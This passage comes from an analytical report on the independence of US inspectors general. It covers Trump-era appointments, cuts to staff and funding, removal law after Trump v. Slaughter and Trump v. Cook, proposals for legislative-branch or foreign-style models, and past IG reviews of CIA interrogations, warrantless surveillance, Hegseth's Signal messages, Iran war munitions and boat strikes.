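The 2022 law did not change whom a president may nominate as a permanent IG, so Trump could still install an ally if the Senate agreed. By May 2026, the Senate had confirmed eight of his nominees, who run the IG offices at Defense, the CIA, the intelligence community, Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, Labor and the Small Business Administration. Goldsmith judged that most had ties to the administration and did not seem committed to their offices' independence.

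Three of the eight oversee secret programs. Platte Moring, the Defense Department's IG, was a political appointee in Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed him in a single vote on a batch of nominees, and he later froze his staff's proposal to review how the military chose targets in its strikes on suspected drug boats. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's IG, had advised Tulsi Gabbard before overseeing her office. The Senate had confirmed Peter Thomson as the CIA's IG by late September 2025. He doesn't have to publish his reports, so outsiders have little basis for judging his work.

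An IG's ties to the administration do not determine how the IG will behave. Goldsmith's most puzzling example is Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman who became the Labor Department's IG in December 2025. His office aggressively investigated Lori Chavez-DeRemer, the labor secretary, over allegations that included travel fraud and a relationship with a staff member, and several people around her resigned.

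Later reporting by NOTUS makes this example less reassuring. Two people familiar with the matter said that almost as soon as D'Esposito arrived, he fired the career official leading the inquiry into the alleged relationship. Chavez-DeRemer has since left, but D'Esposito's office has not published its report. He has also appeared with Trump at a campaign event and urged New Yorkers to vote Republican.

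At Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason went from advising the secretary, Doug Collins, to investigating his department. Her office used to publish early alerts about especially serious problems, but she ended them after Collins's staff complained that they were distracting. She also stopped briefing congressional committees before reports came out. According to drafts, she cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from at least one report.

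Mason told NOTUS that the alerts had done little good, that the doctors were outside the report's scope, and that she alone makes the final decisions. Each of those choices might be defensible, but several spared the secretary criticism. T. March Bell, the IG at Health and Human Services, has been more direct, describing the job as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump".

At these eight offices, the law delayed but did not prevent the arrival of the president's chosen IGs. The Labor Department's office waited almost 11 months for D'Esposito, and the one at Veterans Affairs waited no more than eight for Mason. Delay can be useful, as when Stebbins finished his report on Hegseth before Moring took over.

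Congress had expected the Senate to act as a check on nominees, and Executive Functions blames the Senate for failing to do so. Goldsmith thinks acting officials serve the public better for now than dozens more confirmed loyalists would. He is probably right given that choice, but acting officials have little security, because the president can replace one with another IG employee on 30 days' notice.

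### Staff and money

The 2022 rules protect the head of an IG's office but do little for the auditors and investigators who work there. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the average IG office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff at the end of May 2026 than in December 2024.

Output fell too. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, from October 2025 to March 2026, the average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than it had averaged from 2020 to 2024. The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

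| IG office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Cabinet average | −19% | −25% |

Staff cuts may not explain the whole decline. The government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, almost a quarter of the half-year, which alone could explain a good part of the 15% drop in audits. The shutdown less easily explains why investigations fell most where staffing fell most, since it affected nearly every department. Each report also counts the same in these figures, whether it is a short report on one clinic or a study of a national program.

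The average is a poor guide to secret programs because it does not cover the CIA's IG or the IC IG. It can also hide a department that has done well. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) counted 93 oversight reports and advisories, with 353 recommendations, in the six months to September 2025. The office estimated that it returned $8 to the government for every dollar it spent that fiscal year. It was clearly still working under its acting IG, but these figures do not show whether it was doing less than before.

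The administration says its staff cuts across the government are a way to improve efficiency. Its fiscal year 2027 budget proposed further cuts for IGs. Government Executive (2026) quotes the Partnership's warning that a 28% budget cut would mean fewer and slower audits and investigations.

On average, Congress has declined to cut IGs' funding since fiscal year 2024. But the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* points out that the administration can still reduce their staff by laying people off, paying them to leave or not filling vacancies. By May 2026, staffing had already fallen as far as the administration had projected for the end of fiscal year 2027.

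A short-staffed office also has an excuse for avoiding an awkward case. The Justice Department's IG office declined to investigate allegations that the FBI had fired people for political reasons, citing "limited resources" as one reason. That may be true, but an outsider cannot easily tell a real shortage from a reluctance to upset the administration, and the president does not have to notify Congress about either.

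### CIGIE's funds and the Pentagon's complaint process

The 2022 rules on removal and replacement did not protect CIGIE when the White House budget office, led by Russell Vought, withheld the council's money in the fall of 2025, because Vought had not removed anyone. Public Citizen describes the move as an attempt to close the council completely.

In May 2026, CIGIE's members elected Mason, an IG close to the administration, as chair. House Republicans have also advanced a bill to abolish the council and move some of its duties to the budget office. That change might give the White House influence over misconduct complaints against the IGs who investigate its appointees.

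In a speech to senior officers on 30 September 2025, Hegseth called the Pentagon's IG complaint process "weaponized" and promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints. He argued that officers' careers stalled while they waited for investigators to clear them. This is a real problem, since an innocent officer can miss a promotion when a weak complaint takes a year to resolve.

Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties feared the two men's actions would discourage whistleblowers and weaken IG offices. Faster decisions on weak complaints could help everyone, including the IGs. Ending anonymous complaints would be more damaging, particularly in a classified program with a few dozen staff, where complainants who give their names to the wrong person may be easy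 to punish.

Hegseth also had a personal interest in the matter. When he announced the overhaul, Stebbins was still investigating his Signal messages.

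## Can Congress make an inspector general harder to remove, or move the office elsewhere?

Congress could try to give IGs for-cause protection, which would let a president fire them only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Courts would probably strike this down for the IGs at Defense, the CIA and the intelligence community, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of a regulatory commission. Congress can still restrict who replaces a fired IG. It could also move the office from the president's control to its own, but auditors who work for Congress have a harder time getting secret records.

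### The president's power to remove officials

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president and sets out how the president appoints officials, but apart from impeachment it has no rule for removing them. The Supreme Court addressed removal in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court sided with Wilson, reasoning that a president who is responsible for carrying out the laws must be able to remove the people who carry them out for him.

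Nine years later the Court made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Franklin Roosevelt had fired one of its commissioners, William Humphrey, although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* the Court ruled against Roosevelt because it thought the commission assisted Congress and the courts and used no executive power. Congress later created dozens of bodies with similar protection.

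An official's rank matters too. Principal officers, such as the Secretary of Defense, answer directly to the president, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers work under an officer who ranks below the president, and Congress can let the president, a department head or a court appoint them without Senate confirmation.

In 1886 the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the firing of an inferior officer appointed by a department head. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court extended this power to cover the independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed by a special court to investigate senior officials. The Attorney General could fire the counsel only for good cause, and the Court upheld that limit because it left the president enough control to perform his constitutional duties.

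*Morrison* is the best precedent for protecting IGs from removal. The independent counsel in that case also investigated the government from inside, and could prosecute people, which IGs cannot. But the Court has since read the case narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes a later summary in which the *Morrison* exception covers "inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". An IG makes no policy for the agency, though running a large office might count as administrative authority.

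### Two decisions on the same day

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. IGs had received a similar message about "changing priorities" two months earlier. Slaughter sued, and lower courts ruled for her based on *Humphrey's Executor*.

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court, so the president must be able to fire the people who do these things.

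Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power. He also left open the status of some specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, and did not explicitly address whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought this silence offered "cold comfort". Inferior officers also use some executive power, and she found little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to principal officers. The government's lawyer had not denied that the reasoning applied more broadly. *Morrison* therefore remains a precedent, but its position is insecure.

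The other decision, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to fire her over allegations of mortgage fraud, but five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. They held that her for-cause protection was constitutional, although the government had not challenged it.

The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history, seeing it as a continuation of the tradition of the early national banks. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and left it to directors who answered only to private stockholders. Its successor, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, five of them appointed by the president. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

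The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for similar founding-era examples in cases about other officials. This would probably not help IGs. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) traces IGs in various forms back to the Revolutionary War, but an army's inspector normally works for its commander.

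A closer match is the Comptroller of the Treasury, who checked the government's accounts. In 1789 James Madison proposed giving the comptroller a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The two sides in *Slaughter* disagreed about how much independence Madison intended. On the majority's reading, the president could have removed even this official at will.

### Does the ruling reach inspectors general?

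Suppose Congress gave the DoD IG for-cause protection and a president ignored it. The president's lawyers would argue like this:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
2. Anyone who uses that power does so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to fire them.
3. An IG uses executive power.
4. The president must therefore be able to fire an IG.

*Slaughter* nearly rules out an attack on step 1. The inspector general would have to dispute step 3 or argue that *Morrison* provides an exception to step 2.

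There is a decent case against step 3. An IG issues no rules for the public, decides no cases against private parties, and can only recommend that the agency make changes. Roberts himself contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier decision had said might merely help Congress legislate. Much of an IG's work fits that description, because the law requires IGs to keep Congress informed.

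But IGs also subpoena private companies, and some of their investigators have police powers. Elsewhere in the same opinion, Roberts called investigative powers "quintessentially executive". He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An IG's office sits inside a department and advises its head as well as Congress, so a court could easily decide that Congress had foisted the office on the President.

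It is harder for Congress to protect an IG from removal or move the office elsewhere when the IG takes on more work. Laguarda (2021), in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*, argues that IGs lose independence when agencies or Congress give them tasks that parallel the agency's own regulatory programs. Such tasks would also make an IG look more like an ordinary executive official to a court.

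The *Morrison* argument depends on whether an IG is an inferior officer. Supervision by an agency head suggests that an IG is one, and Senate confirmation does not rule it out, because Congress can require confirmation for inferior officers too. An IG would also have only one layer of protection, since the president can fire the Secretary of Defense or the DNI at will. The arrangement the Court struck down in 2010 had two layers, because only officials who were themselves protected could fire the protected officials below them.

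An IG might not be an officer. *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, quotes an analysis for Congress that found IGs "do not appear to fit neatly" into the usual categories. No court had decided the point, though one federal trial court held that members of the IGs' own misconduct committee are not officers. Serving on that committee is a small part of an IG's job.

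The officers protected in the 1886 and 1988 cases had been appointed by someone other than the president. The president appoints the DoD IG, the CIA's IG and the IC IG, so the Court would have to extend a doubtful precedent to protect them, which seems unlikely. Eichenthal and his coauthors proposed for-cause protection in May 2026, but *Slaughter* made that part of their plan outdated within weeks.

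The IGs of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have a stronger claim to protection from removal, because their agencies' directors appoint them. Congress has already protected the Postal Service's IG, whom the Postal Service's governors appoint for seven years and may remove only for cause. At a spy agency, though, the same arrangement would let the official under audit choose the auditor. Congress could instead have a court appoint the IG, as it did with the independent counsel, but the current Supreme Court would probably object to judges choosing the Pentagon's auditor.

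The prohibition power creates a similar dilemma. A Secretary of Defense who can halt an audit plainly supervises the IG, which supports the argument that the IG is an inferior officer. If Congress repealed this power in order to make the IG more independent, it would weaken the legal argument for making the IG harder to fire.

### Notice, terms, successors and confirmation

Weaker protections are more likely to survive a court challenge because they leave the final decision on removal to the president. Some would help much more than others.

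A duty to explain a removal to Congress is probably constitutional, since the president can still fire the IG after giving reasons. The 30-day wait is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with, and the wait does that for a month. The limits on suspending an IG during the wait are even more vulnerable, because they keep the IG at work. If a court struck down the wait, it could leave the duty to give reasons in place, as the Supreme Court has usually removed only the invalid part of such laws.

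*Cook* strengthens the notice rule slightly by confirming that a judge can sometimes keep an official in office during a lawsuit. But Cook herself had a fixed term and could be fired only for cause. An IG has neither protection, so a judge could still refuse to reinstate a fired IG, as in *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Congress should be able to give IGs fixed terms, as long as the president can still remove them early. The majority in Slaughter accepted that Madison favored limited terms for executive officers on that condition. A term of, say, seven years would make it normal for an IG to stay when a new president arrives, and a president who ended it early would have to do so visibly.

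A fixed term would not stop a determined president, as Sotomayor pointed out about the FTC's seven-year terms. It would also create vacancies that a president could fill without firing anyone. An IG who could be reappointed would have a reason to avoid publishing embarrassing findings in the last year or two of the term. A single long, nonrenewable term would remove that incentive.

Limits on who can succeed a fired IG look both lawful and useful. They don't prevent a removal, so *Slaughter* does not directly apply to them, but they reduce what a president gains from one. Firing an IG to stop an investigation makes little sense if a deputy who knows the case immediately takes over. Trump has mostly followed the 2022 version of these limits.

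Congress could make it harder for political appointees in IG offices to become acting IGs. For example, it could require an acting IG to be a career official, or to have several years' experience in IG work instead of 90 days. A president might object that this leaves too few people to choose from, and that objection would be stronger in a small intelligence agency than across the whole government.

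The Constitution provides for **Senate confirmation**, and *Slaughter* reaffirmed it. Senators can refuse a nominee with close ties to the agency head, or insist that a nominee promise to finish particular inquiries. This power is legally secure, but its effect depends on senators' willingness to use it, and they have recently confirmed several of the president's allies. Congress could also require confirmation for the two defense intelligence IGs whom directors now appoint. That would make those IGs somewhat more independent of the directors, but it would weaken their legal claim to for-cause protection.

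Congress can also use its control of funding once a dispute arises. Just Security describes how Congress used the budget of the Commerce Department's general counsel as leverage when the department threatened to withhold records from its IG, and the department gave way. This requires no change to removal law, but it needs a majority in both chambers that cares about the dispute.

### Moving inspectors general into the legislative branch

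Congress could move IGs out of the president's branch and into its own, as a Just Security article proposed after the mass firing of 2025. The article argues that finding waste and reporting it to Congress fits naturally with Congress's own oversight of the government. The IGs could form a single new agency, or GAO could coordinate them.

What Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* about agencies that help Congress has made the idea more attractive. GAO is an example of that independence. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only for cause, after notice and a hearing, and by a joint resolution, which the president can sign or veto. The president still appoints the Comptroller General, after a commission of congressional leaders recommends names.

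Woodrow Wilson vetoed the first version of the law in 1920 because he thought he should be able to fire the Comptroller General. Warren Harding signed a later version. Herbert Hoover tried to dismantle the Comptroller General's office in 1932, but it survived.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not exercise executive powers because Congress could remove him. Inspectors general who moved to the legislative branch would therefore probably have to give up arrests and search warrants, and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department. These limits would matter more in a bribery case than in an audit of a badly run weapons program.

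Access is the bigger loss. Laguarda describes IGs as valuable to Congress because they are "hard-wired" into the executive branch. An IG's auditors can often search an agency's computer systems directly, without asking anyone to select the files. The IG also has direct access to the agency head. An outside auditor must request files and wait for them, and may never learn what the agency left out.

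Secret programs make this worse. When an IG asks for access to a compartmented program, any dispute stays within the executive branch. If the IG worked for Congress, the agency could treat the request as Congress asking for the president's secrets, and the president could claim executive privilege. Even if Congress copied the IGs' present access rights word for word into a new law, the president's lawyers would have a new argument against those rights.

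Moving the office to Congress would not take politics out of the job either. Roberts warned that officials whom Congress shields from the president often become more subservient to Congress. A legislative IG would be safe from a hostile president, but Congress could underfund the office when the president's party controlled both chambers and did not want to hear the IG's findings.

### Relying on the Government Accountability Office

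Congress could instead leave IGs where they are and ask GAO to do more. GAO's head is already hard to remove, and its experienced auditors regularly examine weapons programs. GAO can also sue an agency that withholds records, which an IG cannot do to the agency it inspects.

The U.S. Code bars GAO from suing over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2011, the DNI directed intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO, but generally kept it from auditing their core work, such as collection operations and analysis. GAO can therefore examine an intelligence agency's hiring or building purchases much more easily than its intelligence work.

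GAO is currently a poor substitute for an IG inside a secret program. The executive branch could let GAO see more by changing the directive. Congress could also lift the restriction on lawsuits, though a president might still resist a court order to hand over intelligence records.

GAO is better suited to checking the IGs themselves. Its *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) examined CIGIE's misconduct committee. From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, which led to 460 cases for review, and completed 15 reports of investigation. GAO concluded that the committee needed stronger oversight and policies to make its investigations consistent. An IG who had become too friendly with the agency head might fear an audit like this more than a question from a busy congressional committee.

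### The reform proposals of 2026

Much of the debate among IGs in 2026 has been about CIGIE, which a House Republican bill, the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act, would abolish. In July, fifteen former IGs who had served under presidents of both parties opposed the bill in a letter, *Former IGs to Congress*, published by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The group said the bill would concentrate control of federal oversight in the Executive Office of the President.

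The House Oversight Committee still voted for the bill in September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). Earlier that month, a panel of former CIGIE leaders had recommended its own reforms to the council, according to Newhouse's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026).

The bill's supporters can cite GAO's findings, since a council that investigates its own members inconsistently does need reform. But moving those investigations to the White House would weaken the protections against removal. A president must give Congress detailed reasons for firing an IG, and an official finding of misconduct is an easy reason to give. If the president's staff ran the investigation, they could produce that finding themselves.

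The allegations against Cook, who had for-cause protection, came from a Trump appointee who headed another federal agency. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court worried that without a demanding standard of cause, any alleged misstep could become "a ready pretext" for removal. IGs have no such standard to protect them, so it matters a great deal who investigates them.

### New Zealand and Australia

Other democracies have given inspectors both secure tenure and access to secrets. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the country's two main intelligence agencies. Under the Intelligence and Security Act 2017, the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, appoints the inspector on the recommendation of New Zealand's House of Representatives. The Governor-General can remove the inspector only at the House's request and on a stated ground such as misconduct, neglect of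 duty or incapacity.

The agencies must give the inspector access to their security records. The inspector can also question witnesses under oath and enter an agency's premises after notifying its head. A New Zealand government usually has the votes to win in the House, so it could probably force an inspector out if it had a plausible ground. But it would have to argue for the removal in public, before members who could ask what the inspector had been investigating.

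Australia has an inspector-general with the same title. The prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before recommending a candidate, and the Governor-General can dismiss the inspector only on grounds such as misbehavior or incapacity. This protection is somewhat weaker than New Zealand's because Parliament doesn't have to vote on a dismissal. The Australian inspector can compel intelligence officials to produce documents and answer questions, whereas a US IG cannot subpoena their own agency.

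| Office | Who appoints | Who can remove, and why | Access to intelligence records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIA IG or IC IG | President, with Senate consent | President, for any reason, after 30 days' notice | Broad, unless the agency head prohibits an inquiry |
| Comptroller General (GAO) | President, with Senate consent, after Congress recommends names | Congress, for cause, by joint resolution | Limited; no lawsuits over designated intelligence activities |
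| New Zealand's inspector-general | Governor-General, on the House's recommendation | Governor-General, at the House's request, on stated grounds | Security records of both agencies |
| Australia's inspector-general | Governor-General, after the prime minister consults the opposition leader | Governor-General, on stated grounds | Can compel documents and answers |

Both inspectors work outside the agencies they examine, which shows that an auditor can see an agency's secrets without belonging to it. But the United States could not easily copy New Zealand's design, in which the legislature controls the inspector's removal and the inspector has compulsory powers inside the executive's most secret agencies. Under *Bowsher*, an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive powers, and under *Slaughter*, an official who exercises them must generally be removable by the president.

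## What have inspectors general found in secret programs, and what did they miss?

IGs have documented abusive interrogations, poor legal advice behind a secret surveillance program, and a weapons shortage that officials had denied. But they have usually begun their reviews after a program was under way, and senior officials have rarely faced consequences for the findings.

### The CIA's interrogations

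After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. Its interrogators used harsh methods on some of them, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel they are drowning. John Helgerson, the CIA's IG, learned of the program in November 2002 from the head of the agency's clandestine service. In January 2003 the same official reported that interrogators had used unauthorized methods on a prisoner, and some employees told the IG's office they were worried about human rights violations. Helgerson opened a review that month and finished it in May 2004.

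He found that interrogators had gone beyond what the Justice Department had approved. They threatened one prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, and they waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times.

Helgerson also challenged the legal advice behind the program. According to Radsan and Ryan Check's study of the CIA's IG, lawyers at the CIA and the Justice Department had considered the methods acceptable as long as they stopped short of torture. Helgerson, who was not a lawyer, pointed out that the US had also agreed to a ban on cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. He warned that several methods used together could have a worse effect than any one alone.

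Helgerson made ten recommendations. In February 2005 Porter Goss, the CIA's director, testified that the agency had carried out eight of them, but that summer the Senate intelligence committee counted only five. The committee could make its own count because Helgerson had sent it the recommendations. Check and Radsan think the two branches might otherwise never have argued about the issue.

The review's effect on the interrogations is less clear. In May 2005 the Justice Department responded to the concern about combined methods with a new opinion that approved combining them. The CIA didn't waterboard anyone after 2003, and Check and Radsan suggest that the IG's investigations may be part of the reason. The timing only partly supports this, because the last known waterboarding took place in March 2003, more than a year before Helgerson reported, though he had already started asking questions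 by then. The program continued until President Obama ended it in January 2009.

The public waited longer than Congress to see the review. The CIA released a heavily redacted version in 2008 and a fuller one in August 2009, more than five years after Helgerson finished it.

### Hayden's inquiry into the inspector general

Helgerson's other major report met more resistance. After a joint inquiry into the 2001 attacks, Congress asked him whether any CIA officers should be held accountable for the agency's failures beforehand. In September 2004 he gave a draft to the acting director, who sent it back with a request for more information. Goss became director later that month, and Radsan and Check report that he blocked distribution of the draft and asked Helgerson to avoid conclusions about individuals.

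Congress got the report in August 2005, nearly three years after requesting it, and the public got a summary two years later. Helgerson criticized George Tenet, the director at the time of the attacks, for having no effective plan against terrorism. He recommended that the CIA set up a board to consider punishments, rather than proposing any himself, but Goss declined to create one.

In 2007 Michael Hayden, who had succeeded Goss, asked an adviser, Robert Deitz, to examine the IG's office. Some CIA officers complained that Helgerson had stopped being impartial and was on a "crusade" against people who had worked on controversial programs. After the inquiry, Helgerson agreed to tell officers more about their interviews with his staff and to give them more opportunity to comment on draft reports.

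Those changes were fairly reasonable. GAO's auditing standards also call for auditors to get the views of the people they criticize, and an officer whose career is at stake should be able to correct a mistake. The inquiry itself was a problem because Hayden had it conducted by Deitz, his own adviser at the CIA and formerly his general counsel at the National Security Agency (NSA). Hayden had no power to fire Helgerson, but he could put the IG's staff under investigation while they were investigating his agency. Check and Radsan called the result a victory for the CIA's operators and a loss for the IG.

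### Warrantless surveillance

Hayden was director of the NSA when it began the surveillance program that IGs found hardest to access. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court order. The agency also collected records of Americans' phone calls and emails in bulk.

The White House decided who could know about the program, and the NSA's IG was not read in until August 2002, ten months after it began. In a 2009 draft history, which later leaked, the IG's staff wrote that they could not determine the exact reasons for the delay. The agency's general counsel told them the president had not allowed the IG to be read in sooner. Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to bring in the IG before the program had settled down. Joel Brenner, the IG who was read in, noted that he had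 only taken the job in April 2002.

Nobody had to use a prohibition power to keep the IG out. The delay also affected the program itself. According to the draft history, the IG's staff learned in February 2003 that some violations had never been reported to the officials who were supposed to oversee them, because none of those officials was cleared to read the report.

*The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005. In July 2008 Congress ordered the IGs of the agencies involved to review it within a year. The IGs of the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA, the NSA and the DNI's office together interviewed about 200 people and published an unclassified report on 10 July 2009. Five important witnesses, including Tenet and former attorney general John Ashcroft, refused to talk to them.

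The IGs found that one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, had written the early opinions that justified the program. Hardly anyone else at the department was allowed to know about the program, so nobody checked his work properly, and later officials found serious errors of fact and law in it. When the IGs asked whether the program had helped to stop terrorists, senior officials said it was useful, but most interviewees had trouble naming a specific success.

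This was impressive work, but it would have been more useful in 2002. By 2009 the program had moved under the supervision of a special court and Congress had rewritten the law, so the IGs were mostly explaining something that had already changed. The public also learned less than the IGs did, because the unclassified report mentioned only "other intelligence activities" where the classified one described the bulk collection of phone and email records. Most Americans first heard about the bulk collection in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

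### Hegseth's Signal messages

The DoD IG's two best-known recent reports depended on facts that the Pentagon did not want to discuss, though neither was about a secret program as such. In March 2025 a journalist at *The Atlantic* revealed that he had accidentally been added to a Signal group chat in which senior officials discussed plans to bomb Houthi rebels in Yemen. The top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the IG to investigate.

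Steven Stebbins, the acting IG, opened an evaluation in early April and published the 84-page report on 4 December 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he found Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending nonpublic information about the strikes from his own phone. Stebbins concluded that this could have endangered the mission and the people carrying it out.

Hegseth declined to be interviewed and sent a written statement. Stebbins could not compel him to testify, but could still reach a conclusion because *The Atlantic* had published much of the chat. Stebbins would have had far less evidence if the chat had not included a journalist.

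Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, called the review a "TOTAL exoneration" that proved no classified information had been shared, according to Moore (2025). Parnell was only partly right. The details matched material that the military had marked secret, but a Secretary of Defense can declassify such material, so Stebbins did not accuse Hegseth of leaking secrets illegally. Stebbins did find a clear violation of policy and a risk to American pilots, so the review did not exonerate Hegseth, though he kept his job.

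### The munitions shortage in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. News organizations soon reported that American forces were running short of advanced missiles and interceptors, and the Pentagon repeatedly denied it. On 14 September Platte Moring, the DoD IG, published a report with the watchdog offices at the State Department and USAID. They wrote that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" and exposed bottlenecks in making replacements.

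The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) pairs that finding with President Trump's remark, made the same month, that the country had more munitions than it could ever think of using. Goldsmith's *Inspectors General Live!* (2026) reports that Trump later called the IG's claim "mostly fake news".

Moring didn't choose to write about the war. Section 419 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires these reports, and works like this:

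1. A military operation abroad that counts as an "overseas contingency operation" lasts more than 60 days.
2. The chair of CIGIE picks a lead IG from among the IGs of the Defense Department, the State Department and USAID.
3. The three offices draw up a joint plan for overseeing the operation.
4. Every quarter, the lead IG sends Congress a report on the operation and makes it public.
5. The duty ends after the first full fiscal year in which Congress provides less than $100 million for the operation.

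Congress passed the first version in the defense authorization act for 2013 and expanded it in the act for 2020. The chair of CIGIE named Moring for the Iran war on 12 May 2026, 73 days after the fighting began.

In 2019 Trump complained about the quarterly reports on American wars and told Patrick Shanahan, the acting Secretary of Defense, to stop them. Glenn Fine, who was running the DoD IG's office, told senior officials that the law required him to write and publish the reports and that he would continue. Goldsmith notes that Fine issued several more over the following year, and that the reports continued without interruption after Trump pushed him out in 2020.

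Fine's argument was effective partly because it was dull. He didn't have to defend his judgment about which reports were worth doing. A Secretary of Defense who wanted to stop him would have had to tell him to break the law, or use the prohibition power and explain that to Congress. Goldsmith thinks Hegseth might have tried to use the prohibition power against Moring in 2026, but considers it debatable whether the power covers reports like these.

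DoD OIG's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) put the cost of the Iran war at $33.4 billion by 29 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions. The total excluded repairs to bases, where Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings. The office also counted four service members killed in July as casualties of the war, whereas the administration had listed them in a separate category.

The Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026) noted that journalists had reported much of this over the previous six months, though the estimate of $184 million in damage to diplomatic buildings had not been public before. The IGs added official confirmation, which is harder for a government to dismiss than a story based on unnamed sources.

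DoD OIG's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a report under the same law on a different operation, describes how the IGs compile these reports. They ask the agencies for information, add published sources, and send the draft back to the agencies twice for comments and corrections. The munitions finding is stronger because the agencies had these chances to correct it, but weaker because the IGs don't verify what the agencies tell them outside separate audits and investigations.

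If Moring's office followed the same method for Iran, the Pentagon had two chances to dispute the passage about shortages before it was published. The information also came from the Pentagon's own acquisition office, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But under this method, if an agency gave the IGs a false figure that suited it, nobody would necessarily check. Moring published something that the department knew and its leaders had denied, which is valuable but takes a different skill from finding something that the department has hidden from its IG.

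### The boat strikes

Moring behaved differently when he had a choice. On 2 September 2025 the US military began blowing up boats that it said were smuggling drugs. Staff in the DoD IG's office proposed evaluating how the military chose its targets. Moring froze the proposal because he wanted "to consult department leadership" first and feared that the review "could become highly political", according to *New York Times* reporting that Goldsmith cites in Executive Functions.

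An IG can reasonably talk to the department before starting a review, to avoid duplicating work or interfering with an operation. The second reason is much weaker, because almost any review of whether the military is killing the right people will be political, and Congress created independent IGs partly so that someone could do such work anyway.

The office later opened an evaluation in a letter dated 11 May 2026, though it is unclear whether this was the frozen proposal or a new one. The evaluation will examine whether the military followed its own six-phase procedure for choosing and attacking targets, which runs from the commander's intentions to an assessment afterward. Finley (2026) reported in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* that the office will not consider whether the strikes were legal and gave no date for finishing. By then the strikes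 had killed at least 193 people.

The evaluation was still under way at the end of June, and neither the DoD IG nor the offices working with it had completed an oversight report on the operation by then. The strikes continued in the meantime. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that one on 30 November 2026 killed six people.

Even a narrow evaluation of the targeting procedure could turn up something important. It should cover how Southern Command, which runs the operation, decides whether to destroy a boat or have the Coast Guard stop it, though the answer may stay classified. Southern Command had told the IG's office that it could not explain that decision in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *US military's Operation Southern Spear has cost more than $640 million*. But a finding that every step was followed would not show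 that the people on the boats were smugglers or that killing them was lawful.

### What scholars have concluded

Radsan and Check compared the CIA IG's major investigations before and after Congress made the office independent in 1989. They described the independent office's results, "charitably", as mixed, and doubted that much would have been different under the old system.

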